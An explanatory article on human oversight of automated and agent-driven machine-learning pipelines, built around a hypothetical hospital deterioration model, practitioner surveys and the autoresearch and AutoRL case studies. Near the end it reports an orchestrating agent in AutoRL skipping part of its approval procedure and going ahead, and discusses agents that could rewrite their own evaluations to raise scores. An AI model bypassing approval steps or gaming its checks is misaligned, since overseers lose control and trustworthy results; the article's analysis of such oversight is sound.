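# Human oversight of increasingly autonomous machine-learning pipelines

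## What is a machine-learning pipeline, and what does supervising one involve?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer chooses a general mathematical function, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until its outputs come close to the known answers. The adjusted function is the model. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020) describe it in *AutonoML* as a mapping M: Q → R from a set of possible queries to a set of possible responses. For example, a model might map images to yes or no, or past values to a forecast of the next one. In the simplest case, the function is a straight line, y = ax + b, and training finds the a and b that best fit the data.

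A machine-learning pipeline consists of deciding what a model should predict, finding and cleaning the data, training candidate models and choosing between them, connecting the chosen one to the systems in which people will use it, and noticing when it stops working well. Engineers also use the word more narrowly, for the series of data transformations that ends in a prediction. The wider sense matches what *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems* (Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys, 2022) calls the workflow, which it divides into five stages. Software now runs more of those stages on its own, so people increasingly supervise work that they used to do.

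### The five stages

Take a hypothetical hospital that wants to know which patients on its wards will deteriorate, early enough for a nurse or doctor to act.

**Problem formulation and context understanding** turns that wish into a task for a computer. "Deteriorate" has to be defined by events that appear in the records, perhaps an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a death within 24 hours. Counting transfers misses patients who worsen on a night when intensive care has no free bed. Clinicians know about such nights, but an analyst can't learn of them from the table of transfers alone. The hospital also has to decide how many false alarms a nurse can tolerate in a shift, whether its data are good enough, and whether machine learning suits the problem at all. Khuat and colleagues expect technical staff and domain experts to work closely together at this stage.

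**Data engineering** makes the raw records usable. Staff remove errors, fill in missing entries and construct features, which are the model's input variables. Much of this work depends on knowing what the data mean. Khuat and colleagues point out that a computer has no intuition that would lead it to convert a date into a day of the week, whereas people know that much behaviour follows a weekly cycle. Missing entries can also be informative. A blood test may be missing because a doctor saw no need for one, and filling the gap with the ward's average erases that information.

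In **model development**, developers fit the parameters of candidate models on training data. They then compare the candidates on separate validation data and use the results to set the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They judge the finished model on test data, separate from both, because a model chosen for its validation results tends to perform better on the validation data than on new patients. Clinicians should also check which features drive the predictions and whether those features make medical sense.

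**Deployment** connects the model to the hospital's live systems. Live data can differ from training data in unnoticed ways. For example, a laboratory result that the archive dates to eight in the morning may not reach the ward's computer until eleven. Users may also reject a model that passed every technical test, so Khuat and colleagues recommend testing a prototype with them first. They also recommend releasing the model in increments so that engineers can return to an earlier version.

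**Monitoring and maintenance** continue for as long as the model is in use. The main concern is drift, a change over time in the incoming data, or in how those data relate to the outcome, that makes the model less accurate. New equipment, a different admissions policy or a better treatment could cause it. Software can detect many such shifts, but someone still has to weigh the drawbacks of updating the model against those of leaving it alone. If the alerts work, the hospital's nurses will prevent some flagged patients from deteriorating, and the new records will show high-risk patients who never deteriorated. Retraining on those records without accounting for the nurses' interventions would lower the predicted risk for the patients whom the alerts helped.

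### AutoML, AutonoML and agents

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software carries out some steps of the pipeline without step-by-step human direction. AutoML began with tuning hyperparameters, a step in the middle of the pipeline, and then spread to the steps before and after it. A workshop in 2014 formally introduced the name. The hospital's analyst would give an AutoML tool a prepared table and a measure of success, and the tool would try many combinations of model and settings and return the best.

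Autonomous machine learning, or AutonoML, goes further. Kedziora and colleagues use the term for systems that design, build, deploy and maintain models independently, with people ideally only setting up the task and contributing expert knowledge. Its defining addition is adaptation, so an AutonoML system would detect the drift on the wards and retrain the model itself.

Here, an agent is a language-model system that plans and takes many steps with tools, such as running code, with little or no human input between steps. Conventional AutoML searches a set of options its developers defined beforehand, whereas an agent writes code and so can alter almost any step. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) describes the type built for machine-learning engineering. It takes in raw data and a task description in ordinary language, repeatedly writes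 candidate pipelines and scores them on held-out data, and usually returns an executable script and its predictions. The hospital could type a paragraph and get back a model, along with dozens of decisions about missing values, features and exclusions that nobody on the staff had made. Such decisions affect fairness and correctness as well as accuracy, and *Be Fair!* raises the question of where in this process a user could still exercise any oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) also argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them.

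### Three situations

How much a system can do alone depends heavily on its problem constraints, which people set before it starts: the task, the data, the measure of success, the permitted tools and the limits on resources. For a program that plays Go, the rules, the board format and the win-or-lose score provide nearly all of these constraints. The hospital has to set its own: a definition of deterioration, five years of records, a ceiling on false alarms, a ban on sending data outside the building and a computing budget.

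Khuat and colleagues distinguish three situations according to which stages still need a person.

- *Partial automation.* All five stages need people. This was the state of the field when they wrote. Even the most complete commercial products covered the chain from data engineering to simple monitoring, and the three researchers still advised against leaving a project to such a tool without oversight.
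- *Full automation of well-defined problems.* Only problem formulation and context understanding need people. A problem is well defined when its constraints are complete enough that a system can search for a solution without understanding the context.
- *Open-ended environments.* The task, the relevant data or the measure of success may change, and nobody can fix them all in advance. The system takes over context understanding as well, while people go on formulating the problem.

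A hospital's environment is open-ended if a new infectious disease can appear with a course that no past record shows. It is also open-ended if the doctors can decide they would rather know who will benefit from an early transfer than who will get worse, because that changes the problem itself. Ordinary drift, such as the patients slowly growing older, does not make an environment open-ended, and a fully automated system should cope with it by retraining.

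The scheme dates from 2022, and current agents do not fit neatly into any of its situations. An agent will accept a task description that leaves out many of the constraints and fill the gaps itself. Yet people still do much of the work of defining the task. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a case study on retrieving telecom tickets, describes a project built on autonomous research that took 10 weeks, whereas human engineers had needed around 10 months to build the company's earlier baselines. Researchers still had to define the search space, select the implementation specifications and step in when the loop ran into operational trouble. This is one case, and the time saving is based on a comparison with past work, not a controlled trial.

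All three situations concern the need for human input, which is different from the option of giving it. Khuat and colleagues describe the aim of AutoML as removing "the necessity for human engagement, not the option". A stage that can run unattended may still go better with help. *MLE Agents* (2026) gives an example from large-scale recommendation systems, where agents launch and evaluate candidate models continuously without waiting for anyone. After eight consecutive failed attempts to tune the optimiser, the component that adjusts parameters during training, engineers redirected the agent towards changes in model architecture. They also corrected the measure of success after finding that it rewarded the model for predicting trivially easy clicks. None of these interventions paused the loop, but without them it would have kept optimising for a flawed measure.

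### The human roles

"Keeping a human in the loop" can mean very different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who sets a goal, one who approves a plan and one who investigates an incident each see different information and have a different workload, so the phrase does not name a single safeguard that is either present or absent. Seven roles cover most of what people do around a pipeline.

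| Role | What the person does | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Sets the problem constraints | Clinicians and analysts define deterioration and a tolerable rate of false alarms |
| Operating | Runs the system or works with its output | An analyst starts the model search; a nurse responds to alerts |
| Approving | Decides at an approval gate, where the system must stop, whether it may go on | A clinical safety officer releases a new model version |
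| Monitoring | Watches behaviour and results for signs of trouble | The safety officer tracks missed deteriorations month by month |
| Auditing | Checks the process and its results against a standard | An auditor compares error rates between groups of patients |
| Overriding | Rejects, corrects or stops what the system does | A doctor acts despite a low risk score; a committee suspends the model on one ward |
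| Answering for the result | Accounts for it to patients, regulators or a court | The medical director explains a missed case |

These are roles rather than job titles, so one person can hold several. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool, overrides one of its findings and reports the pattern to others, making her both a user and an overseer. The paper also distinguishes three kinds of oversight by their reach: real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight looks at many cases together and may lead to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The hospital needs more than one of these, because a nurse cannot tell from a single false alarm that the model has drifted, and a safety officer's review of monthly totals comes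 too late to help a patient the model missed last night.

Auditing catches a kind of fault that the people closest to the system may overlook, since they tend to check whether it meets its target. Khuat and colleagues imagine a model that allocates a health budget to minimise infections. An auditor who runs a simple test scenario might discover that the model does well on this measure by withdrawing medical support from infected people, which ends the epidemic sooner because they die.

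A person who uses an agent tends to have several roles at once. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an agent's user pursues their own goal while also granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and trying to foresee its consequences.

### Oversight, and the person who clicks "approve"

A person can fill one of these roles without having oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of a process as the extent to which people understand it and exercise informed control over it to produce the outputs they want. The definition was written for AI research and development as a whole, but it applies well to pipelines. Both understanding and control come in degrees.

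Other definitions differ on whether oversight includes monitoring. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring and intervention as the two halves of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats monitoring system performance as a separate duty that an overseer may also have. This difference matters less than it seems to, because on either view someone who can watch a dashboard but change nothing does not have effective oversight.

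Suppose the system messages the hospital's safety officer to request her approval to switch from version 6 of the model to version 7, which scores higher on the validation data. The score is correct, but the agent raised it by adding a feature that records whether a doctor has ordered a blood-gas test. Doctors often order that test once they already suspect that a patient is getting worse, so many of the new alerts will arrive after the staff have noticed the problem. This makes the new version less useful despite its higher score. The officer can't see this from the message, so if she clicks "approve", she does so without understanding the change.

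She may also lack control. The system may have already overwritten version 6, or refusing may only make the same request come back on Monday. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options because the person only seems to influence the system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes a request as notification rather than control if the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible. For the click to be meaningful, the officer would need to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the process, withdraw the system's access and restore a safe earlier state.

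Even these powers may not be enough for effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an effective overseer. Two of them, epistemic access and causal power, correspond roughly to understanding and control. The other two concern the person. They are self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An officer who has handled forty routine requests that week may fail through inattention alone. Mitchell and colleagues call it "approval fatigue" when users stop looking closely at what they approve.

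Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. Their account gives little basis for blaming an officer who could neither see the fault nor stop the release, even if her name is on the form. Gaube and colleagues also warn that holding people responsible for harm they lack the agency to prevent creates an illusion of human control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight" and lists what the reviewer may lack: time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives.

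An approval gate can still be useful. A reviewer with the training history, a clinician's advice and a working way back to version 6 might well have caught the blood-gas feature. But Chan and colleagues distinguish oversight capacity, the ability to oversee, from the oversight an organisation achieves. If the oversight achieved is less than the process needs, they call the shortfall the oversight gap. The hospital could give its officer all of those resources and still lose the benefit if it expects her answer before the weekend.

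## What do people do when only parts of the pipeline are automated?

Under partial automation, AutoML software searches for a good combination of data transformations, model and hyperparameters, while people define the prediction task, build the data set, restrict the search and decide whether to deploy the result. Several field studies describe how people work this way and how much more of their work they would automate.

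### How the search works

Suppose the hospital's analyst has a table with one row for each patient and hour, and a column that records whether the patient deteriorated afterwards. She uploads the table, names the column to predict and picks a measure of success. The tool then looks for the algorithm A and the settings λ that give the lowest error on the validation data:

(A*, λ*) = arg min L(A, λ)

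Here L(A, λ) is the validation error of algorithm A after training with settings λ, and "arg min" means the pair (A, λ) that makes this error smallest. This problem is called combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (Calefato, Quaranta and colleagues, 2023) traces solutions to the 1990s.

Trying every combination would take too long. Three ways of filling in missing entries, five algorithms and four hyperparameters with ten possible values each make 150,000 combinations, which would take 104 days to try at a minute each. Tools therefore try only some of them. Random search picks combinations at random. Sequential model-based optimisation uses the scores so far to estimate which untried combinations look promising, tries one of those, and updates the estimate. Wang, Liao and colleagues explain in *How Much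 Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) that the open-source tools Auto-sklearn and Auto-WEKA use the second method and treat the choice of algorithm as one more setting. Many tools finish by combining several good models into one, called an ensemble.

The search takes the table as given. If the analyst's column counts only transfers to intensive care, the tool will return the model that best predicts transfers. If the table includes the blood-gas feature, the tool will use it unless the analyst deletes that feature. She can also exclude types of model that clinicians can't interpret, or limit the computing time. A researcher interviewed for *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) said he first defines the search space, then the search algorithm, and only then lets the tool build models.

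### Seven levels of automation

Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML to Date and Beyond*, rank tools by how many of a data scientist's tasks they take over.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the programming language; people write all the code | Python, C++ |
| 1 | Runs a basic learning algorithm | A ready-made decision tree |
| 2 | Also helps to tune and compare models, as separate steps | Weka, scikit-learn |
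| 3 | Trains, tunes and compares models in one joint search | Auto-WEKA, DataRobot |
| 4 | Also constructs features | MLBazaar, RapidMiner |
| 5 | Also builds the labelled examples for training and testing | ComposeML combined with a Level 4 tool |
| 6 | Also formulates the task, summarises the results and makes recommendations | None |

Nearly all the tools Karmaker and colleagues found were at Levels 1 to 4. People still did three tasks mostly by hand: formulating the prediction task, building the labelled examples (called prediction engineering in the paper), and summarising the results for the people who would use them.

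To formulate a task, people choose an outcome, the period over which to measure it, and how far ahead the prediction has to come. The hospital might choose "unplanned transfer or death", "within 24 hours" and "at least two hours' notice". Often what people care about is hard to measure, so they choose a substitute. Karmaker and colleagues describe a company that wants to predict how much users enjoy its app but uses the number of sessions per week instead. Someone has to judge whether the substitute is close enough, because the data alone can't show this.

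Prediction engineering then applies the definition to past records. A railway that wants to forecast engine failures caused by "inclement weather" has to decide which wind speeds and temperatures count as inclement, then find matching examples in its archive. Karmaker and colleagues see this as partly a problem of human-computer interaction, because the software would have to infer what the person left unspecified.

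The levels leave out data cleaning, which software already helped with, and deployment, maintenance and monitoring, which data scientists and software engineers handled. Even a Level 6 tool could therefore leave people with a good deal of work. The levels also measure how many tasks are automated but not who checks the results. At the lower levels, domain experts have little access to feature construction or model search and have to wait for the data scientist's results. A Level 4 tool can prompt them to verify the features it has built. In the hospital, that check could matter more than the extra automation, because a nurse would probably know why doctors order a blood-gas test.

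By 2023 the commercial tools covered more stages. Calefato and colleagues compared twelve tools, and all eight of the commercial ones could clean data, deploy a model and monitor it. Of the four open-source tools, one could deploy a model and none could monitor it. But although all 45 practitioners who answered the team's survey used AutoML to train models, very few used it to prepare data. One doubted that anyone could automate data preparation at all, because it depends too much on knowledge of the field.

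### Speed against oversight

For *Fits and Starts*, Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 analysts and managers at organisations ranging from fewer than ten employees to more than 50,000. Eight were using AutoML, ten were experimenting with it, and eleven knew about it but did not plan to use it. One interviewee said that bringing data together took 40 to 50 per cent of the team's time, so a faster model search would not have shortened much of the team's work.

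Where AutoML did help, people valued its speed. They used it for routine tuning and for rough prototypes that showed a client what was possible or exposed a problem in the data before anyone had invested much. The speed also worried them, and several expected colleagues without statistical training to make serious mistakes and never notice. One manager compared giving such colleagues the tools to handing a child a loaded gun, and wanted to restrict them to data scientists.

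Human checks take up some of the time that the tools save, and firms did not always accept this. One manager saw many opportunities to keep people in the loop, but said his industry was cutting out manual steps, such as looking at charts, wherever it could. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland, who worked for the visualisation company Tableau, were surprised at how rarely people used charts to steer a model search. Interviewees found that good charts took a long time to make and often required switching to another program. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland interpreted the mixed attitudes as a sign that people value human involvement when it comes at the right time and in the right form.

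One interviewee thought that a person would spot a clearly wrong forecast more easily than the software would, but others doubted that an ordinary analyst would know what to do next. In the hospital, an analyst might see the number of alerts double over a weekend without being able to tell whether the patients had changed, the laboratory's timestamps had shifted or the last retraining had gone wrong. She would have some of the understanding that oversight requires but very little control over the pipeline.

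### How much automation do users want?

In May 2020, Wang and colleagues surveyed employees of one multinational IT company who had worked on data-science projects. They divided that work into ten stages and asked respondents what level of automation they had at each stage and what level they would prefer. Their scale describes how a person and a system share the work within a single stage, whereas Karmaker's counts the tasks a tool covers.

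- **L0, no automation.** A person does the task.
- **L1, human-directed.** A person chooses the method and its parameters, and the software carries them out.
- **L2, system-suggested.** The system proposes a configuration, and a person approves or changes it before it runs.
- **L3, system-directed.** The system runs by itself and reports its progress, and a person can intervene at any time.
- **L4, full automation.** The system decides and does everything, with nobody in the loop.

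L2 puts an approval gate in front of each step, while L3 relies on monitoring and overriding.

Most respondents said they were working at L0 and would like more help. Averaged over the stages, 42 per cent preferred L2, 22 per cent L3 and 14 per cent L4. More people wanted to approve a step beforehand than wanted to let it run without approval, whether or not someone was watching. Preferences also varied by stage. Every professional group wanted to keep requirements gathering largely manual, and the groups broadly agreed on more automation for feature engineering, model building and deployment. More respondents chose L4 for deployment than for any other stage, but even there it was not the most popular choice.

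Data scientists mostly preferred L2 or L3. Domain experts and non-technical staff generally wanted more automation, except in gathering requirements, where their own knowledge counted. Their preference is understandable, since a doctor has no use for a list of hyperparameters. But these groups are also the least able to check the technical stages they want to leave to the system.

Wang and colleagues concluded that there is "no rationale from user needs for complete automation" of the whole chain, but their survey supports only the narrower claim that most of these respondents did not want it. The respondents were volunteers from one company, recruited through its data-science chat channels and the researchers' own contacts, and only 75 of the 217 finished the questionnaire. Most had little automation at work, so they had to imagine what they were judging. The researchers also didn't ask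 for their reasons. Wang and colleagues mention that full automation might threaten data workers' jobs, which would be a reason to want to stay involved whether or not it made the models better. The hospital's patients also need accurate alerts, whatever level of automation the analyst finds comfortable.

Calefato and colleagues surveyed practitioners, mostly machine-learning engineers, about how they actually use AutoML. None of the 45 respondents ran it without a person in the loop. About half (49 per cent) chose the methods and parameters themselves, 27 per cent approved the system's suggestions, and 20 per cent let the system run while staying able to intervene. One respondent said a "cruise control mode" was needed, and another said in a follow-up interview that people should "stay in the loop to oversee and steer the system". Crisan and Fiore-Gartland also recommend cruise control for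 most of the pipeline. They take the term from earlier research, where it means that the user gives the system a range of options to explore rather than dictating each next step.

Several of Calefato's respondents wanted less involvement in deployment. One engineer, who worked in banking and insurance, argued that people need control while they are trying to understand the data and the model, but that monitoring gives them enough control after release. That may be reasonable for a product recommendation that the company can withdraw an hour later, but on a hospital ward, monitoring would reveal a bad model only after it had missed some patients.

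Some 73 per cent of respondents had high or very high confidence in their tools' results, though 51 per cent rated the transparency of the process low or very low. A benchmark in the same paper suggests that this confidence was sometimes justified. Calefato and colleagues had the tools classify about 7,100 developer comments from the code-sharing site GitHub as positive, negative or neutral. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. DataRobot scored 0.92, level with the best models that researchers had built by hand, while IBM's tool scored 0.58 on the same data. A user who tried only one tool would have had no way of knowing whether its result was strong or weak.

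### Checks and workarounds

When the tools do not offer the control people want, some users build it themselves. Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 AutoML users between May and July 2022, in fields including healthcare, finance and technology. In one of the smaller workarounds, a researcher studying a voice-based tracking app found that the speech service turned "7 to 9" into "729", so she asked participants to say "7 to 9 in the morning". Other workarounds took more effort. A health organisation in Kenya was building its own AutoML platform, partly because it needed better support for Swahili. A research manager in China described interviewing industry experts to learn, for example, how much stock a supply chain should hold, and then writing that knowledge into the search's objective.

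Two interviewees called AutoML a "double black-box", because the tool hides how it chose a model that is itself hard to interpret. Some users responded by watching the learning curves, which show how the error changes during training. A software engineer in finance ran credit scores through both the old model and the new one, and treated a large difference as a warning. This comparison takes little effort and can catch a gross failure, but it misses mistakes that both models make and flags large differences even where the new model is right.

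A data scientist in healthcare remembered a platform that reported only precision for classification, which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate and the hospital's model raises ten alerts, nine of them correct. Its precision is 90 per cent, but it has missed 91 patients. The person approving that model would need to know that the platform didn't report recall, the share of deteriorating patients the model identifies.

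Another user let the tool deploy a new model automatically if its results passed a threshold, in effect replacing the approval gate with a rule he wrote in advance. Such a rule avoids reviewer fatigue, but it is subject to every fault in the measure it uses, so it would have approved version 7 of the hospital's model, with its blood-gas feature.

Workarounds can also interfere with each other. To protect privacy, some organisations removed fields such as gender before anyone uploaded the data. One interviewee warned that masking data can make the models worse. Masking can also make auditing harder, because nobody can compare error rates for men and women if the data doesn't record gender.

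Some people decided against AutoML altogether. Interviewees from healthcare tended to prefer features and models designed by people, because medical data are noisy, experienced staff know the data well, and switching is expensive. Several also objected that no one can hold a tool responsible for an error. That is a reason to keep a person in charge, even though doing so may not improve the results.

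Sun and colleagues found that experienced users invented most of these checks, while people who knew less about machine learning relied on whatever the platform offered. AutoML's makers promote it as a way for non-specialists to use machine learning, but these users are the least likely to have a second model to compare with or to notice that a number is missing.

### Does human involvement improve the results?

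None of these studies compared pipelines that had a person in the loop with pipelines that did not. They recorded what people did, wanted and worried about, which is useful for designing tools but doesn't show how often the engineer's credit-score comparison catches a bad model. People's impressions are a poor substitute for measuring this. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues in which people who gave feedback to a model became less confident in it, even when their feedback had made it more accurate. Researchers would need to compare finished models from both kinds of pipeline on new data, or plant errors and count how many the data scientists find.

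There is still a plausible argument that involvement helps. In *Position*, AutoML researchers Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) call for a "human-centered" approach, arguing that people and search algorithms have complementary strengths. They criticise AutoML systems for being too rigid, for optimising little besides predictive performance, and for working like a button that the user presses once. The last criticism is the most relevant to oversight, because users often have constraints that they can't state in advance and discover only when they discuss intermediate results with domain experts. A system that returns only a finished design gives them no chance to do this. The hospital's analyst, for example, might learn that an alert needs two hours' notice only when a nurse sees a first model and points out that its alerts come too late.

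Lindauer and colleagues acknowledge that such an exchange takes up people's time. They expect the combination to be worth that time, but they do not test this prediction. They also choose to focus on the people who use machine learning and mostly leave those it affects outside the paper's scope. A tool could meet all their demands for flexibility and ease of use, and satisfy the hospital's analysts, without making a wrong alert any less likely to reach a patient.

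The tools in the field studies also predate the language-model agents that now build pipelines. An agent removes much of the rigidity that Lindauer and colleagues criticized, and it can attempt the steps that Karmaker and colleagues found were still manual. Given the railway's request, it could decide what wind speed counts as inclement and carry on. An analyst using a Level 4 tool had to choose that wind speed herself before the search could start, but she may not notice when an agent chooses it for her.

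## Which roles remain when the system can solve any well-defined problem alone?

Suppose the hospital settles every such choice before the search begins, and software can do everything else without help. Khuat and colleagues predict which jobs people would still have if well-defined problems were fully automated in this way. Two 2026 projects, autoresearch and AutoRL, come close to this level of automation for one kind of problem, improving the training of a language model. Some of the predictions can be checked against them.

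### The predicted roles

Some of the predictions are forecasts of what people will do, and others are recommendations about what they should do.

| What people do | Reason | Forecast or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate the problem | Automation frees them from technical work, and the system doesn't understand context | Forecast |
| Guide the search | Experts know things that the system has not encountered | Forecast |
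| Supervise the system and check its results | A good search can still return a flawed model | Recommendation, with a forecast that staff will have time for it |
| Make the decisions where the stakes are high | The system can't judge what its output implies for a particular case | Recommendation |
| Keep legal responsibility | The system only solves a problem that people set | Forecast |
| Learn from the system's solutions | It may find methods that people overlooked | Forecast |

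Formulating the problem can take a lot of work. The designers of a self-driving car have to account for traffic laws, lane markings, weather and physical response times before any search can start. Khuat and colleagues also expect people without technical training to build their own models. A ward manager who wants a model that doctors can interpret would only have to state that preference, and the system would identify which types of model qualify.

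Experts could guide the search without understanding machine learning. Khuat and colleagues cite an experiment on predicting deaths in intensive care, in which software turned patient records into simple rules that each picked out a group of patients. Clinicians judged how each group's risk of death compared with the risk across all patients. The researchers then built a new model that penalised the rules for which the clinicians' judgements differed most from the data.

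A system that has tried only some of the options usually can't determine whether its best result is close to the best possible. The data may also contain human prejudices, and a performance measure may not work as claimed. Khuat and colleagues therefore want human supervisors to be able to review the whole workflow, including why the system chose a model and how that model makes its predictions. The supervisors would accept or reject the results using criteria they had set beforehand. Setting the criteria early matters because a reviewer who has already seen an impressive score may find reasons to accept it.

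The forecast that staff will have time for this is less certain. Khuat and colleagues point out that automated model development has already moved some people into monitoring and auditing. But an employer can also cut staff to save money.

Khuat and colleagues compare the system to an aircraft's autopilot, which handles routine flying while the pilots remain legally responsible for the flight. They expect people who are liable for a system to insist on seeing how it works.

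Khuat and colleagues draw their evidence that people will learn from these systems mostly from games. Strong chess players became interested in the program AlphaZero's unusual pawn advances, and the Go champion Lee Sedol reportedly improved after studying the moves of AlphaGo, the program he had played against. A hospital might learn in a similar way if its system kept discarding the measurements that were hardest for staff to collect. Khuat and colleagues acknowledge that AutoML is too new to show how often this will happen.

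### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, built autoresearch to let an agent improve the training of a small language model. The project has three main files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of instructions that a person writes and revises.

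The agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It then keeps or discards the change and tries another. At five minutes per run, it can do about 100 experiments in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the validation text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. The score doesn't depend on how a model divides text into units, so it allows a fair comparison between different designs.

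Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and it completed 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11 per cent. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a one-night run, after Karpathy had spent months tuning the same kind of training setup by hand. The agent found adjustments he had missed, including settings that affect each other.

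Karpathy concluded that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck" where objective measures exist, because an agent that waits for a person to prompt each step loses most of its speed. He also thinks researchers at the major laboratories trust their own intuition too much. According to Fortune, he believes agents can work without a person prompting each step on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute, such as results from a smaller network. But he expects less progress where results are hard to measure, and The Decoder reports that he told an interviewer "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

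Karpathy's experience supports a narrower claim than "remove yourself". The agent took over running the search and approving each change, and a person probably would have slowed both down. Karpathy still chose the goal, the data, the score and the time limit, and he decided to try the changes on a larger model. This fits the forecast that people will move to formulating problems.

Others who use the setup also restrict what the agent can do. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) forbid the agent to change the evaluation code, the time limit or the data, or to install new software. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) applies a similar loop to recordings of Quran recitation. The agent tests one idea at a time, keeps it only if the score improves, and stops after an hour, 30 experiments or about 15 failures to improve. The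 researchers made the scoring program, the reference text and the instructions read-only. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the data and the scoring program before the first run to detect any later change. The agent saves every experiment separately, and an auditor can replay the whole history even though nobody approved the individual steps.

Even the time limit affects which model scores best. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's setup and kept seven improvements, which lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.978. One improvement removed a layer of the model, which cut its parameters by 8 per cent so that 14.4 per cent more training steps would fit into the five-minute limit. With an hour to train, the larger model might have been better. The agents found a good model for five minutes of training, but a person has to decide whether five minutes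 is the right limit.

### AutoRL

An autoresearch agent waits for each short experiment to finish, but in *AutoRL*, Tang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents supervise training runs still in progress. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program called a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Such a run can last for days, and numerical errors or a faulty grader can ruin it partway through.

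In AutoRL, four agents watch the run for faults and stalled progress. When one of them reports a problem, three others propose changes, criticise each other's proposals and vote. Another agent, the Orchestrator, then decides whether to apply the winning proposal. The researchers choose the starting model, the training data, the objective, the budget and the permitted tools. They also control changes to the objective, access to new data and the budget for later stages. The agents may repair the training grader, but the questions and scoring code used for evaluation stay fixed.

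Tang and colleagues report three main results.

- **A small model, Qwen3-4B.** AutoRL beat both an unchanged training recipe and a single general-purpose agent on all nine benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 66.7 per cent, against 46.7 per cent with the unchanged recipe.
- **A deliberately flawed recipe.** The researchers gave a larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, a crude grader and no limit on how far training could move it from its starting point. Accuracy began at 65.5 per cent. It fell to 56.1 per cent when nobody changed the recipe, and rose to 73.2 per cent when AutoRL repaired the grader and added a limit.
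- **A long run on programming tasks.** Training continued for 14.7 days despite 11 failures. The success rate rose from 52.3 per cent to a peak of 65.1 per cent and ended at 63.2 per cent.

These gains depend partly on when the researchers measured them. The headline figure for the programming run is a 12.8-point improvement at its peak, but the improvement at the last evaluation was 10.9 points. For Qwen3-4B, AutoRL's best score during training was 10.3 points above the unchanged recipe's best, but the gap was 7.6 points at the last step the researchers compared. AutoRL also had more chances to record a high score, since the researchers evaluated it every five steps and the unchanged recipe every ten.

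Four of the nine benchmarks raise a further problem, because their questions also made up the monitoring set that guided the agents during the run. The agents saw only overall scores and sanitised reports of failures, but the scores were enough to show which changes to keep. On those four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B gained an average of 12.5 points over the unchanged recipe, compared with 3.4 points on the other five. This difference doesn't measure the effect of reusing the questions, because all four monitored benchmarks are in mathematics, the subject of the training, while four of the other five test general knowledge or programming. The fifth is also in mathematics, and AutoRL gained 9.8 points on it, so much of the improvement in mathematics is probably real.

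AutoRL gives the approving role to an agent, the Orchestrator. In the main Qwen3-4B run, it considered 51 recommendations, approved 28, deferred 21 and rejected two. Twenty changes reached training, and the agents later withdrew four. This process can catch mistakes before they take effect. In another run, a reviewing agent found that a proposed change to the grader would have accidentally removed the penalty for repetitive answers. When missing metadata blocked the formal completion of that recommendation, however, the Orchestrator reviewed it directly and went ahead. A person might have made the same choice, but approval is a weaker control if the system can decide for itself when to skip part of the procedure.

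The agents were much better at repairs than at new methods. Of their 131 initial proposals in the main run, 110 concerned grading or data, and only three would have changed the learning rule itself. One of these three performed badly in preliminary checks, and the agents set the other two aside in favour of less disruptive adjustments. None of the three reached training, so they may have been good ideas that were rejected too cautiously.

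Tang and colleagues suggest that agents should handle routine supervision and small improvements while researchers concentrate on new concepts. Khuat and colleagues had predicted a different division of labour, in which the system would take over the search for solutions and leave people to define the problem. In AutoRL, people still play an important part in inventing the solutions as well. One run can't show whether this reflects a lasting limit of agents or how the researchers organised the discussion.

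### The measure of success and the sealed test set

A search that judges every option by the same measure of success can't show that the measure is wrong. The click-prediction score that engineers had to correct in *MLE Agents* was as objective as any measure Karpathy has in mind, but it was still a poor guide to what the engineers wanted.

Agents can help repair one measure if their work is checked against a separate one that they cannot change. AutoRL's agents repaired a training grader that had mismatched multiple-choice options and mishandled units, and the separate evaluation then showed whether the model had improved. If the agents had also been free to rewrite that evaluation, a higher score could have meant either a better model or an easier test. Someone outside the search has to choose the final measure and decide when to change it.

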